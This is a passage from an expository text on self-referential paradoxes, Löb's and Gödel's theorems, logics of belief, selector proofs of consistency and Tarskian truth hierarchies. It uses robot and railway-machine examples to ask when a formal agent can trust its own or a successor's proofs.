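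Curry's sentence also limits what an agent can gain by tolerating contradictions. Some philosophers accept that the liar sentence is both true and false, and adopt a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Graham Priest holds this view, but he points out in an essay for the journal Inference (2021) that this response doesn't work against Curry's argument, which proves an arbitrary sentence without passing through a contradiction. Priest therefore looks for the fault in contraction or modus ponens. He also compares the argument with the proof of Löb's theorem, which uses almost the same steps with provability in place of truth.

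### Which principles clash

The table lists the combinations that fail in classical logic. Apart from the first row, each assumes enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma.

| Combination | Argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Property comprehension | Russell | Contradiction |
| Capture, release | Liar | Contradiction |
| Capture | Liar | The agent endorses L and ¬L |
| Release, necessitation | Montague, Curry | Contradiction |
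| Release, endorsement of release, closure | Knower | Contradiction |
| Endorsement of release, closure, introspection | Thomason | The agent endorses K and ¬K |
| Consistency of endorsements, necessitation, distribution, introspection | Believer | Contradiction |

Release appears in only three of the rows, so removing it does not necessarily solve the problem. Most rows also lack necessitation. Because no single principle causes all the contradictions, a proposed logic needs to be checked against every row.

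### Three outputs in a log

The diagonal lemma can make these sentences look like curiosities that a careful designer could filter out. Ordinary disclaimers show otherwise. Suppose that the robot with the blocks has produced exactly three outputs:

1. The dotted block is on the black one.
2. The striped block is on the table.
3. At least one of my outputs is false.

Suppose first that outputs 1 and 2 are true. If output 3 is true, then some output is false, and that output can only be output 3. If output 3 is false, then no output is false, so output 3 is true. Both cases are contradictory, so the log is paradoxical.

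Now suppose that someone has moved the striped block to the floor. Output 2 is false, so output 3 is true, and nothing is odd about it. Only the block's position has changed, and the log is the same as before, so a program that inspected only the text could not tell the two cases apart.

In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) describes how Russell reportedly asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell considered this answer the only falsehood Moore had ever told. But if everything else Moore said was true, the answer was paradoxical, like output 3, and Russell had missed this despite his expertise in paradoxes. Kripke concludes that ordinary statements about truth are "risky", because almost any of them can become paradoxical if the facts are unfavourable.

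The risk also arises between speakers. In Kripke's main example, Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Neither sentence mentions itself, but they are paradoxical if Nixon's other assertions about Watergate divide evenly into true and false and everything else Jones says about it is true. In most other circumstances they have ordinary truth values.

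A ban on circular reference would remove these cases, along with all harmless circular references, but it wouldn't remove every paradox. Stephen Yablo found one in 1985 that can be restated for an endless line of agents, each building the next. Every agent outputs "Nothing that any later agent outputs is true." Suppose one of these outputs is true. Then all later outputs are untrue, including the next agent's. But the next agent's output must be true, because everything after it is untrue, and this is a contradiction. So none of the outputs is true. But then everything after the first agent's output is untrue, which makes the first output true, and this is also a contradiction. No agent has referred to itself or to any earlier agent. If the line is finite, the paradox disappears, because the last agent's output is trivially true and all the others are false.

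### Sentences that vouch for themselves

Suppose output 3 is instead "All my outputs are true." If output 1 or output 2 is false, this new output is false. If both are true, we can consistently call it true, since all three outputs are then true. We can also consistently call it false, since it is then a false output, and so not all the outputs are true.

| Outputs 1 and 2 | "At least one of my outputs is false" | "All my outputs are true" |
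|---|---|---|
| Both true | Paradoxical | Consistent as true and as false |
| At least one false | True | False |

The simplest sentence of this kind is the truth-teller, "This sentence is true." Kripke calls it ungrounded. To find out whether a sentence about truth is true, we look at the sentences it is about, and if those are also about truth, we look further. A sentence is grounded if this search settles its value by ending in sentences that don't mention truth. For the truth-teller, the search only leads back to the same sentence.

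A general self-trust claim is in the same position when it covers itself and everything else the agent endorses is true. The claim is consistent by itself, and the contradictions come from the principles that a designer adds to it. But its consistency is not evidence that it is true, because its negation is equally consistent with the facts about the agent's other outputs.

Philosophers call such cases hypodoxes. Another standard example is the set of all sets that are members of themselves. Šujan (2024), in *Set-Theoretic Hypodoxes and co-Russell's Paradox*, finds that whether this set is a member of itself depends on the theory. The answer is no in standard set theory, where the set is empty because no set contains itself, but yes in a version of positive set theory. Šujan doubts that hypodoxes form a special category, because weak set theories also leave open many other questions about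 which sets contain themselves.

Whether a theory proves a sentence equivalent to its own endorsement also depends on E. If E is ordinary provability, the sentence is a theorem, by Löb's theorem, but if E is a new symbol with few axioms, the theory may neither prove nor refute it.

Even a more powerful program, given all the facts about the blocks, could not sort the safe sentences from the dangerous ones. This follows from an observation by Vann McGee, which Gorbow cites. Take any sentence P of arithmetic, and let S be equivalent to "S is true if and only if P". If P is true, S amounts to "S is true", the harmless truth-teller, and if P is false, S amounts to "S is not true", the liar. The naive principle for S, T⌜S⌝ ↔ S, is provably equivalent to P. A program that could always tell whether this principle was safe to adopt would therefore decide every question of arithmetic, which no program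 can do.

A strict enough grammar check can still exclude every paradox, for example by forbidding the agent to apply T to any sentence containing T. But it then also excludes the disclaimer, even when one of the other outputs is false and the disclaimer is plainly true.

### An impossibility theorem with a missing premise

Someone who has to judge a proposed trust predicate will also meet arguments that no such predicate can exist, and these need the same line-by-line reading. Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, consider a predicate Trans, where Trans⌜A⌝ means that a system transparently discloses the sentence A. Their theorem is that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a Trans that meets two conditions:

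- Trans is sound: the theory proves that every transparent sentence is true.
- Trans is total: the theory proves, for every y, Trans(y) ∨ ¬Trans(y).

Let Trans(y) be the formula y ≠ y, which is true of nothing. Every transparent sentence is then true, because there are none. The second condition holds for every predicate, because A ∨ ¬A is always a theorem of classical logic. The empty predicate therefore meets both conditions, and the theorem is false as stated.

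The proof goes wrong in its second half. The first half takes a sentence S equivalent to ¬Trans⌜S⌝ and supposes that the theory proves Trans⌜S⌝. Soundness then gives S, which contradicts Trans⌜S⌝. This works if soundness lets the theory infer S from Trans⌜S⌝. The second half supposes that the theory does not prove Trans⌜S⌝, and Alpay and Alakkad infer from totality that it proves ¬Trans⌜S⌝. But a theory can prove a disjunction without proving either disjunct. From ¬Trans⌜S⌝ they correctly derive S, but then say that soundness requires the theory to prove Trans⌜S⌝. Soundness only allows the inference from transparency to truth. The step from a proof of S to Trans⌜S⌝ is necessitation, which is not among the stated conditions.

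One of the two ways to repair the theorem is to assume necessitation for Trans and strengthen soundness to the release schema, Trans⌜A⌝ → A. This gives Montague's theorem and removes the need for totality.

The other repair keeps soundness as a rule, so that whenever the theory proves Trans⌜A⌝ it also proves A. It adds necessitation, and it requires the theory to settle every case by proving either Trans⌜A⌝ or ¬Trans⌜A⌝. The original proof then works, and it needs all three assumptions:

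- Without necessitation, the empty predicate y ≠ y meets the other two.
- Without soundness, the universal predicate y = y meets the other two.
- Without the requirement to settle every case, provability in Peano arithmetic meets the other two.

Alpay and Alakkad conclude that some opacity is necessary for consistency. The repaired theorems support a similar conclusion, but only for a system that must disclose whatever it proves. Any theorem of this kind is worth testing with the empty and universal predicates, since the check takes a minute and will often reveal a missing premise.

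## Why an agent cannot prove its own soundness, and which logics of belief fail for the same reason

Montague's theorem applies when a designer chooses axioms for a new predicate E. If E is instead Prov, provability in the agent's own theory, arithmetic already determines how it behaves. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that the theory proves an instance of release, Prov⌜A⌝ → A, only when it already proves A, so the instances it can prove are no use to the agent.

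### Löb's theorem

The proof relies on three facts about Prov, known as the derivability conditions. Let S be the agent's theory.

- Necessitation: if S proves A, then S proves Prov⌜A⌝.
- Distribution: S proves Prov⌜A → B⌝ → (Prov⌜A⌝ → Prov⌜B⌝).
- Introspection: S proves Prov⌜A⌝ → Prov⌜Prov⌜A⌝⌝.

Necessitation holds because S can check any proof by computation. Distribution holds because adding one line to a proof of A → B and a proof of A gives a proof of B. Introspection takes the most work, since S has to prove in general what necessitation establishes case by case. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, notes that all three conditions hold once S has a modest amount of induction, but that introspection may fail in a theory as weak as Q.

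Löb's theorem states that if S proves Prov⌜A⌝ → A, then S proves A. Each line below is a theorem of S.

1. Prov⌜A⌝ → A, by assumption.
2. C ↔ (Prov⌜C⌝ → A), by the diagonal lemma.
3. Prov⌜C → (Prov⌜C⌝ → A)⌝, from line 2 by necessitation.
4. Prov⌜C⌝ → Prov⌜Prov⌜C⌝ → A⌝, from line 3 by distribution.
5. Prov⌜C⌝ → (Prov⌜Prov⌜C⌝⌝ → Prov⌜A⌝), from line 4 by distribution.
6. Prov⌜C⌝ → Prov⌜Prov⌜C⌝⌝, by introspection.
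7. Prov⌜C⌝ → Prov⌜A⌝, from lines 5 and 6.
8. Prov⌜C⌝ → A, from lines 7 and 1.
9. C, from lines 2 and 8.
10. Prov⌜C⌝, from line 9 by necessitation.
11. A, from lines 8 and 10.

C is Curry's sentence with provability in place of endorsement. Curry's argument applies release to C itself. Löb's proof replaces that step with lines 3 to 7 and applies release only to A, in line 8, so a single instance of release is enough to prove A.

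In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) checked the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. They also checked a version that S can prove about itself, Prov⌜Prov⌜A⌝ → A⌝ → Prov⌜A⌝, known as the formalised Löb's theorem.

### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

Let A be 0 = 1. S refutes 0 = 1, so Prov⌜0 = 1⌝ → 0 = 1 is equivalent in S to ¬Prov⌜0 = 1⌝, the statement that S is consistent. If S proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem S also proves 0 = 1. A consistent S therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

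Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose that S proves Prov⌜A⌝ → A, and add ¬A to S as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that S does not prove A. A contradiction in the enlarged theory would amount to a proof of A in S, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so S proves A. For an agent, then, vouching for its own proofs of A is equivalent to claiming that it could deny A without contradicting itself.

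S usually cannot refute its own consistency either. Saitou and Noguchi point out that this follows if S obeys the converse of necessitation, because a proof of Prov⌜0 = 1⌝ would then yield a proof of 0 = 1.

### Believing every proof without being able to say why

Suppose someone gives the railway machine a complete proof that the new signalling program is safe. The machine can check the proof, accept the conclusion, and prove that it has a proof. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent any of this. But before it has the proof, the machine cannot prove "if I can prove that the program is safe, then it is safe". If it could, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that the program is safe, without inspecting the program.

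As Graham Priest stresses in the essay in Inference, every instance of Prov⌜A⌝ → A is true if S is sound, including those S cannot prove. An observer with a stronger theory can prove them all, but the agent itself only behaves as if they were true. Ahrenbach recalls that Smullyan called reasoners "modest" if they are confident in the particular beliefs they can prove but not in their beliefs generally. By Löb's theorem, any consistent reasoner is modest if it satisfies the three conditions and can form the sentence C.

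The agent can still vouch for proofs of limited length. For any fixed number k, S proves "if A has a proof of at most k symbols, then A", because there are only finitely many strings of that length to check. If one of them is a proof of A, S proves A, and otherwise S proves that there isn't one. Grigoryan (2026), in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, mentions bounded proofs as a partial way around the theorem but adds that they fail for deep reasoning. Checking every string takes time exponential in k, but an exhaustive search is not always necessary. Grobner cites Pudlák's result that Peano arithmetic can prove "no contradiction has a proof of length at most m" in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with m. The agent must still fix the bound in advance, though, and a report that some proof exists doesn't include a bound.

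### The usual logics of knowledge and belief

Most formal models of agents describe knowledge and belief with operators. Kφ means that the agent knows φ, and Bφ means that it believes φ. The table shows three standard logics, all of which have necessitation and distribution. Negative introspection is the principle that if an agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't know it, and likewise for belief.

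| Logic | Models | Release | Consistency | Introspection | Negative introspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | Knowledge | Axiom | Follows | Axiom | Absent |
| S5 | Knowledge | Axiom | Follows | Follows | Axiom |
| KD45 | Belief | Absent | Axiom | Axiom | Axiom |

Ahrenbach asks what happens to these logics if the agent can reason about self-referential sentences, including φ ↔ (Kφ → ψ) and φ ↔ (Bφ → ψ). All three have necessitation, distribution and introspection, so the formalised Löb's theorem holds in each.

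S4 and S5 then prove every sentence. Release gives Kφ → φ for any φ, and necessitation gives K(Kφ → φ). Kφ follows by the formalised Löb's theorem, and φ then follows by release.

KD45 allows the agent to be wrong, and requires only that it never believes both a sentence and its negation. But it combines the four principles of the believer paradox, so it is inconsistent too. Löb's theorem gives a shorter proof. Consistency gives ¬B⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, and this is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. By necessitation the agent believes this conditional, and the formalised Löb's theorem then gives B⊥, which contradicts ¬B⊥.

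Kraus and Lehmann's system combines knowledge and belief, and both operators cause it to fail. The knowledge operator obeys S5. The belief operator makes B(Bφ → φ) a theorem, so the agent believes every sentence, although an axiom requires its beliefs to be consistent.

A defender of these logics can keep them consistent by rejecting the self-referential sentences, but a reflective agent doesn't have that option. Giving up release for knowledge would also block the argument against S4 and S5, but Ahrenbach refuses to do so because an agent could then know something false.

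### Two repairs and their refutation

Ahrenbach attributes the problem to the combination of introspection and consistency, and proposes two logics without introspection. Both must also omit negative introspection, because it would reintroduce introspection. Each logic adds a condition on what the agent may believe, to keep its beliefs tied to evidence.

| Axiom or rule | In symbols | Logic |
|---|---|---|
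| Distribution | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), and likewise for B | Both |
| Release for knowledge | Kφ → φ | Both |
| Consistency of belief | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | Both |
| Knowledge implies belief | Kφ → Bφ | Both |
| Necessitation for knowledge | from a proof of φ, infer Kφ | Both |
| Reasonable belief | Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ | First |
| Supported belief | Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ | Second |

Reasonable belief requires that an agent that believes φ does not also believe that it fails to know φ. Supported belief requires only that the agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach considers a stronger condition, Bφ → BKφ, but rejects it as overconfident because the agent would take all its beliefs for knowledge. Together with the axiom that knowledge implies belief, this condition would also restore introspection.

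Both logics are inconsistent for the agents Ahrenbach wants to describe, because the knowledge operator keeps release and necessitation. Ahrenbach allows the sentence φ ↔ (Kφ → ψ) for any ψ. If ψ is a contradiction, this is equivalent to φ ↔ ¬Kφ, and Montague's argument applies. Release gives ¬Kφ, φ follows, and necessitation then gives Kφ. The argument doesn't use introspection, so dropping introspection cannot stop it, and introspection was never the main problem with S4 and S5.

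Ahrenbach also offers a countermodel meant to show that Löb's theorem doesn't follow in the first logic. In this model, an agent believes φ at a world if φ is true at every world the agent considers possible there. There are two worlds, w and v. At both, the agent considers only v possible, and p is false at v. Bp is therefore false at both worlds, which makes Bp → p true at v. So B(Bp → p) is true at w while Bp is false there, and Löb's theorem fails.

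The countermodel shows that the axioms alone don't imply Löb's theorem, but it cannot represent an agent that can form a sentence φ equivalent to ¬Bφ. The only world accessible from v is v itself, so Bφ is true at v exactly when φ is. At v, φ ↔ ¬Bφ therefore reduces to φ ↔ ¬φ, which no assignment of truth values satisfies.

### What is left of belief

The belief operator B is easier to reconcile with self-reference if we remove the knowledge operator K. This also removes the conditions of reasonable and supported belief, since both mention knowledge. The remaining principles are distribution, consistency and necessitation, which we now have to state for B directly. These are compatible with self-reference. Take an endless row of worlds, each of which sees only the next. The sentence φ ↔ ¬Bφ then requires φ to alternate between true and false along the row, which is possible. The Friedman–Sheard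 theory FS is a stronger check, because its truth predicate obeys the same three principles even with the full diagonal lemma.

The only self-trust claim that an agent with this operator can keep is the weakest one, that it never believes a contradiction. The agent can assert this claim and also believes it. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply, because B lacks introspection. Montague's theorem rules out adding release, and the agent cannot even believe every instance of it. To see this, let κ be equivalent to B¬κ. If the agent believes B¬κ → ¬κ, the knower argument proves B¬κ, and therefore κ. Necessitation then gives Bκ, so the agent believes both κ and ¬κ, which violates consistency.

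Introspection also has to fail in ordinary cases. Saitou and Noguchi checked a version of Gödel's second theorem, due to Jeroslow, that replaces introspection with a condition on one sentence. Let J be equivalent to "J is refutable", and suppose that S proves both J → Prov⌜J⌝ and its own consistency, in the form "no sentence is both provable and refutable". If J were true, it would be both provable and refutable, so S proves ¬J. But then S also proves that J is refutable, which is equivalent to J, so S proves a contradiction. For belief, the condition on J amounts to one instance of introspection, B¬J → BB¬J. Weakening introspection may not be enough, since *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) derives variants of Löb's theorem from weakened forms of it.

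### A different predicate or a weaker arithmetic

Another way around Gödel's theorem is to change the predicate. J. Barkley Rosser counted a sentence as provable if it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code. In a consistent theory, this picks out exactly the theorems. Saitou and Noguchi confirm that a theory can prove its own consistency when it is stated with a predicate of this kind. But this offers limited reassurance, because the statement would hold even if S had a proof of 0 = 1. S has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with a small code, so any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code doesn't count.

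Dan Willard keeps the ordinary meaning of consistency and weakens the arithmetic. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, describes theories with an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with this one. The diagonal lemma makes such an axiom easy to write, but adding it to Peano arithmetic produces an inconsistent theory, by Gödel's theorem. Willard's theories remain consistent because they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. They treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers, so they can still verify particular cases such as 6 × 7 = 42.

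The explanation lies in how fast numbers grow under repeated doubling and repeated squaring. Doubling 2 n times gives 2ⁿ⁺¹, which has roughly n binary digits, while squaring it n times gives a number with roughly 2ⁿ digits. The proofs of Gödel's second theorem need a number that encodes a description of itself. Repeated squaring defines, in a few steps, a number with far more digits than it takes to write those steps down, whereas a number defined by repeated doubling has too few digits to encode even its own definition.

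Such a theory can also treat some theorems of a stronger theory as true. For each sentence Φ of the form "every number has some checkable property", Willard adds the axiom "if Peano arithmetic proves Φ, then Φ". If the signalling program's safety can be written in this form, a machine with this theory could install the program after learning that Peano arithmetic proves it safe, without seeing the proof. But these axioms give release only for Peano arithmetic's proofs. The theory can state only that its own proofs never establish both such a sentence and its negation.

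In Willard's theories, even that claim covers only proofs by semantic tableaux. Such a proof assumes the negation of the statement to be proved and splits it into cases until every case contains a contradiction. Tableaux prove the same theorems as ordinary proofs, but they have no modus ponens, so the proofs can be much longer. If tableaux may use A ∨ ¬A as an axiom anywhere, short proofs become possible again, but Willard shows that the theory becomes inconsistent. Willard can allow the reuse of earlier results only if they have a simple logical form.

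Results by Pudlák and Robert Solovay set a much tighter limit for ordinary proofs with modus ponens. A theory with the usual laws of addition and multiplication cannot prove its own consistency if it proves that every number has a successor, even if it treats both operations as relations. To prove its own consistency and still chain its conclusions in the normal way, an agent would have to stop assuming that it can always add 1. This is a serious loss, because the checklist requires ordinary reasoning to survive.

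The "I am consistent" axiom isn't evidence of consistency, since an inconsistent theory can also contain it. Our reason to believe the axiom comes from outside the theory. Willard notes that Peano arithmetic proves only that if the stronger theory whose theorems Willard's theory adopts is consistent, then Willard's theory is too. If that stronger theory is Peano arithmetic itself, Peano arithmetic cannot prove the condition, because it cannot prove its own consistency.

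### What counts as a proof of consistency

Sergei Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that it is about consistency. He argues, in work going back to *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), that the sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1" is stronger than consistency. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this sentence, so some interpretation of the axioms makes it false. Under that interpretation, the "proof" of 0 = 1 has a code larger than every ordinary number. Consistency concerns only real proofs, which are finite lists and never have such codes. Artemov would therefore express consistency as an infinite series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, and so on.

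Peano arithmetic proves each statement in the series. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, also gives what he calls a selector proof, which is a program that writes out a proof of the nth statement for any n, together with a single proof in Peano arithmetic that the program always succeeds. Given a derivation d, the program measures the complexity of the formulas in it. Peano arithmetic cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity. The program uses the definition for d's complexity to prove that every line of d is true and that 0 = 1 is not, so d cannot end with 0 = 1.

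Weaver's third machine was in nearly this position. It had proved that every instance was provable, but it could not go into service without the generalisation. If Artemov is right, the rule for going into service required the wrong thing. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) adds that knowing only that proofs exist is not enough, because deriving the instances from that knowledge takes a further assumption about the theory. A selector avoids the need for this assumption by producing the proofs.

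A trivial program also fits the definition. Grobner describes one that checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n doesn't, the program writes out the check. If n does, the program uses the contradiction to prove that n doesn't code such a proof. This works even for an inconsistent theory, so the program's success is no evidence of consistency. Artemov excludes such programs by requiring the selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. Grobner formalizes this by requiring the program to collect the finitely many axioms used in the derivation and rely on a proof that they are consistent. Selectors of this kind exist for Peano arithmetic and standard set theory.

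Proofs in Peano arithmetic will not reassure someone who doubts it, because those proofs would exist even if it were inconsistent. Artemov replies that people are persuaded by the informal argument, and that the formal version only shows that the argument needs no stronger axioms. That seems a fair description of what the result achieves, but the agent still has to trust the principles it argues from. The objection to the usual consistency sentence also applies to any other sentence about all numbers, since any such sentence can fail under these strange interpretations. One example is "the program never turns two conflicting signals green", and designers do not usually conclude that such a sentence misstates what they want.

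Selectors don't give the agent release, the schema Prov⌜A⌝ → A, whatever we decide to call consistency. Artemov shows that they add no theorems, because any instance with a selector proof also has an ordinary one. By Löb's theorem, they therefore can't give the agent release for an unproved A. Artemov does list "local reflection", a common name for release, among the principles that Peano arithmetic can prove about itself using selectors, but this can only be the version about particular proofs, "if p is a proof of A, then A". The cases of the assistant's report, the proof that is too long to write and the damaged record remain unresolved.

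Peano arithmetic has no selector proof that it remains consistent when its usual consistency sentence is added as an axiom. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) calls this "a firm upper limit" on Artemov's programme.

### Putting the trust outside the logic

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for self-trust among an agent's theorems. An agent that acts on conclusions reached in S already assumes that S describes its surroundings correctly. This assumption concerns how the sentences of S relate to the world, and S has no truth predicate with which to state it. On this view, Löb's theorem shows only that S cannot settle a question outside its scope. The agent trusts S from outside the system, as people do when they rely on a proof, and can trust any proof in S in the same way, whoever wrote it.

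This is a reasonable account of proofs the agent has in front of it, but the difficulty is with proofs it hasn't seen. Suppose the assistant reports a proof of A in S that the railway machine hasn't seen. If the outside belief doesn't allow the machine to infer A, the belief has no effect on what the machine does, and the machine still has to fetch the proof. If the belief does allow the inference, the machine is reasoning from the premise "whatever S proves is true". Its actual logic is then S with this premise added, which we can call S′.

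S′ is consistent if S is sound, and it lets the machine act on the report. But the premise doesn't cover S′ itself, as with the axiom under the checklist's second demand, so the machine still cannot accept unseen proofs from an assistant that reasons in S′, or its own future proofs.

Both agents may hold the outside belief and still accept only proofs written in S, which lets the machine rely on the assistant. But the decision to rely on it depends on the soundness of S, which cannot be proved in S, so the decision fails the standard that the machine applies to everything else. To justify the decision, the machine needs S′, and to prove S′ sound, it needs an even stronger logic.

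## Ranking the agent's statements: types, levels and stratification

An agent that moves from S to a stronger theory S′ in order to justify its trust in S has begun to sort its statements into levels. The oldest remedy for the paradoxes requires such sorting. It assigns every predicate a level and allows it to apply only to things of lower levels. Bertrand Russell developed this rule for properties and Alfred Tarski for sentences. W. V. Quine later kept Russell's check on definitions but dropped the levels.

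### Russell's types

In the simplest version, objects such as blocks have type 0, properties of objects have type 1, properties of those properties have type 2, and so on. "y applies to x" is grammatical only if the type of y is exactly one higher than the type of x. No number is one higher than itself, so neither "x applies to x" nor "x does not apply to x" is grammatical. Comprehension can still apply to every grammatical formula. Holmes (2026), in *Some context for the recent proof of the consistency of Quine's set*, remarks that the axioms look exactly like those of naive set theory, except that the language has no formula for the disastrous instance.

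Suppose the robot's property "is a standard I endorse" has type 2 and applies to type 1 standards such as "is a stable stack". The robot then cannot grammatically ask whether it endorses this property. It can introduce a type 3 property that applies to type 2 standards, but it cannot grammatically ask the same question about the new property.

People often credit Russell with this system, but Holmes and Wilshaw (2015), in *New Foundations is consistent*, point out that the one in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* (1910) was much more complicated. Its *ramified* types follow from the vicious circle principle: "Whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection." For example, having every property of a reliable robot is itself a property. It has type 1 like those properties, but its definition refers to all of them. Ramified type theory therefore divides each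 type into orders. A property has order 0 if its definition doesn't refer to any totality of properties, order 1 if it refers to all properties of order 0, and so on.

The principle rules out the self-trust claim "Everything I endorse is true", because that claim is about all the agent's endorsements and so cannot be one of them.

Russell's ban on circular definitions also rules out useful mathematics. One standard definition counts something as a natural number if it has every property that 0 has and that passes from each number to the next. Being a natural number is one of those properties, so the definition is circular in Russell's sense. To recover such definitions, Russell added the axiom of reducibility, by which every property applies to the same things as some property of order 0. Holmes and Wilshaw note that this in effect cancels the restrictions that the orders had imposed. Frank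 Ramsey preferred to drop the orders and keep the types. He argued that "the tallest man in the room" harmlessly describes a man by reference to a group that includes him, because he exists whether or not anyone describes him. Ramsey's reply suits properties that exist before anyone defines them. It is less convincing for endorsements, because an agent that makes the self-trust claim adds to the endorsements that the claim is about.

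Types need levels too. In the type theories behind modern proof-checking programs, types belong to a collection called a universe, and Russell's paradox returns if the universe belongs to itself. *A Naïve Encoding of Russell's Paradox in Type Theory* (Qu, 2026) gives a short derivation. It represents a set as a type paired with a condition, and the set's members are the things of that type that meet the condition. If the universe belongs to itself, the collection of all such pairs is also a type, so we can pair it with the condition "x is not a member of x". The resulting pair is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. The derivation also assumes that any two proofs of the same identity are equal. Qu verified it in two proof-checking programs after switching off the test that normally blocks it.

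### Levels of truth

Simple types don't stop the liar paradox, because the diagonal lemma works with code numbers, which all have the same type no matter what the sentences they code are about. Tarski assigned levels to languages instead. L₀ can describe blocks and numbers but has no truth predicate. L₁ adds a predicate T₁, with the axiom T₁⌜A⌝ ↔ A for every sentence A of L₀ and a further axiom that T₁ holds of nothing else. L₂ adds T₂, which does the same for the sentences of L₁, and so on.

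The diagonal lemma still supplies a sentence λ equivalent to ¬T₁⌜λ⌝, but it is now harmless:

1. λ contains T₁, so it is not a sentence of L₀.
2. ¬T₁⌜λ⌝, because T₁ holds only of sentences of L₀.
3. λ, from line 2.
4. T₂⌜λ⌝, because λ is a sentence of L₁.

Lines 2 and 4 don't conflict, because T₁ and T₂ are different predicates. Montague's derivation fails for a similar reason if the designer also gives E levels. An agent that proves a sentence containing E₁ may infer only that it endorses the sentence at level 2.

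With levels, the robot's three-output log is no longer paradoxical when outputs 1 and 2 are correct about where the blocks are. Let "false₁" mean "a sentence of L₀ that is not true₁", and likewise for higher levels.

| Output | Level | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The dotted block is on the black one. | 0 | True₁ |
| 2. The striped block is on the table. | 0 | True₁ |
| 3. At least one of my outputs is false₁. | 1 | False₂ |

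The disclaimer is false, since it concerns only outputs 1 and 2, and both are true. If someone moves the striped block to the floor, the disclaimer becomes true. If "false₁" meant only "not true₁", output 3 would count as an example of what it describes merely because it isn't in L₀, and so would be trivially true.

"All my outputs are true" also gets a definite value if we restrict it to outputs of level 0. Before, nothing determined whether it was true or false. Now it is true, but it no longer applies to itself.

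### Climbing a tower of theories

Proof also has levels. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic, and for each finite n, let Sₙ₊₁ be Sₙ plus uniform reflection for Sₙ. Combining all these theories gives S_ω, and adding uniform reflection for S_ω gives S_ω₊₁. The subscripts are ordinals, which number the positions in a sequence that may continue after infinitely many steps, and ω is the first infinite ordinal. Alan Turing studied such towers in 1939, adding a consistency statement at each step, and Solomon Feferman extended the work to reflection principles in 1962.

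Goodstein sequences show how much one step can add. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then rewrite the result using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits.

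Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, although it can prove it for any particular starting number. Peano arithmetic even proves that every instance is provable, but it cannot conclude from this that every instance is true. The same step was missing for the machine that could not go into service. Uniform reflection supplies that step, so S₁ proves Goodstein's theorem. Adding only the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent would not be enough.

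Goodstein's proof replaces the base with ω at every stage. The number 4 is 2², which becomes ω^ω. Next, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, which becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it. A strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends, so the numbers eventually reach 0.

Chains of trust end for the same reason. If an agent reasons in one theory of the tower and builds only successors whose theories it can prove sound with its reflection axioms, each successor must reason in a theory with a smaller ordinal. An agent in S₅ can start a chain of at most five successors. An agent in S_ω can give its first successor S₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ or any other finite stage, but that choice limits how many can follow. Starting higher postpones the choice, but the chain is still finite. The limit also applies outside this tower. Harvey Friedman,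 Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently proved that no program can list an endless series of consistent theories containing arithmetic, each of which proves that the next is consistent.

Turing showed that every true sentence of the form "every number has the checkable property P" is provable at stage ω + 1 of some tower, and Feferman showed that towers built with reflection prove every truth of arithmetic. Turing's proof depends on how the tower describes its infinite stage. To define S_ω, we need a program that lists the stages below it. Turing's program lists S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, checking each number for P as it goes. If it finds a number without P, it lists S_ω₊₁ instead.

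If some number lacked P, S_ω would include S_ω₊₁, and with it the axiom that S_ω is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, S_ω would then be inconsistent. S_ω₊₁ can formalize this argument and has the axiom that S_ω is consistent, so it proves that every number has P. To trust this proof, however, an agent has to know that the program really lists S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, which it does only if every number has P, so the agent learns nothing from the proof that it didn't already need to know.

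Mathematicians who use proof-checking software also accept a step up to stronger assumptions. *New Foundations is consistent* (Wilshaw, 2024) cites Mario Carneiro's result that the logic of Lean is consistent if ZFC, the standard set theory, remains consistent when we add axioms for any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. These are infinities too large for ZFC to prove that they exist.

### Quine's stratified definitions

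An agent that uses types has to repeat itself. Simple type theory has a separate empty set and a separate number 3 at each sufficiently high type, and anything provable about one type is also provable about the next. In 1937 Quine proposed treating all the copies as one. The resulting theory, New Foundations (NF), has only one kind of object. Its axioms are extensionality, which makes sets with the same members identical, and the instances of comprehension for *stratified* conditions.

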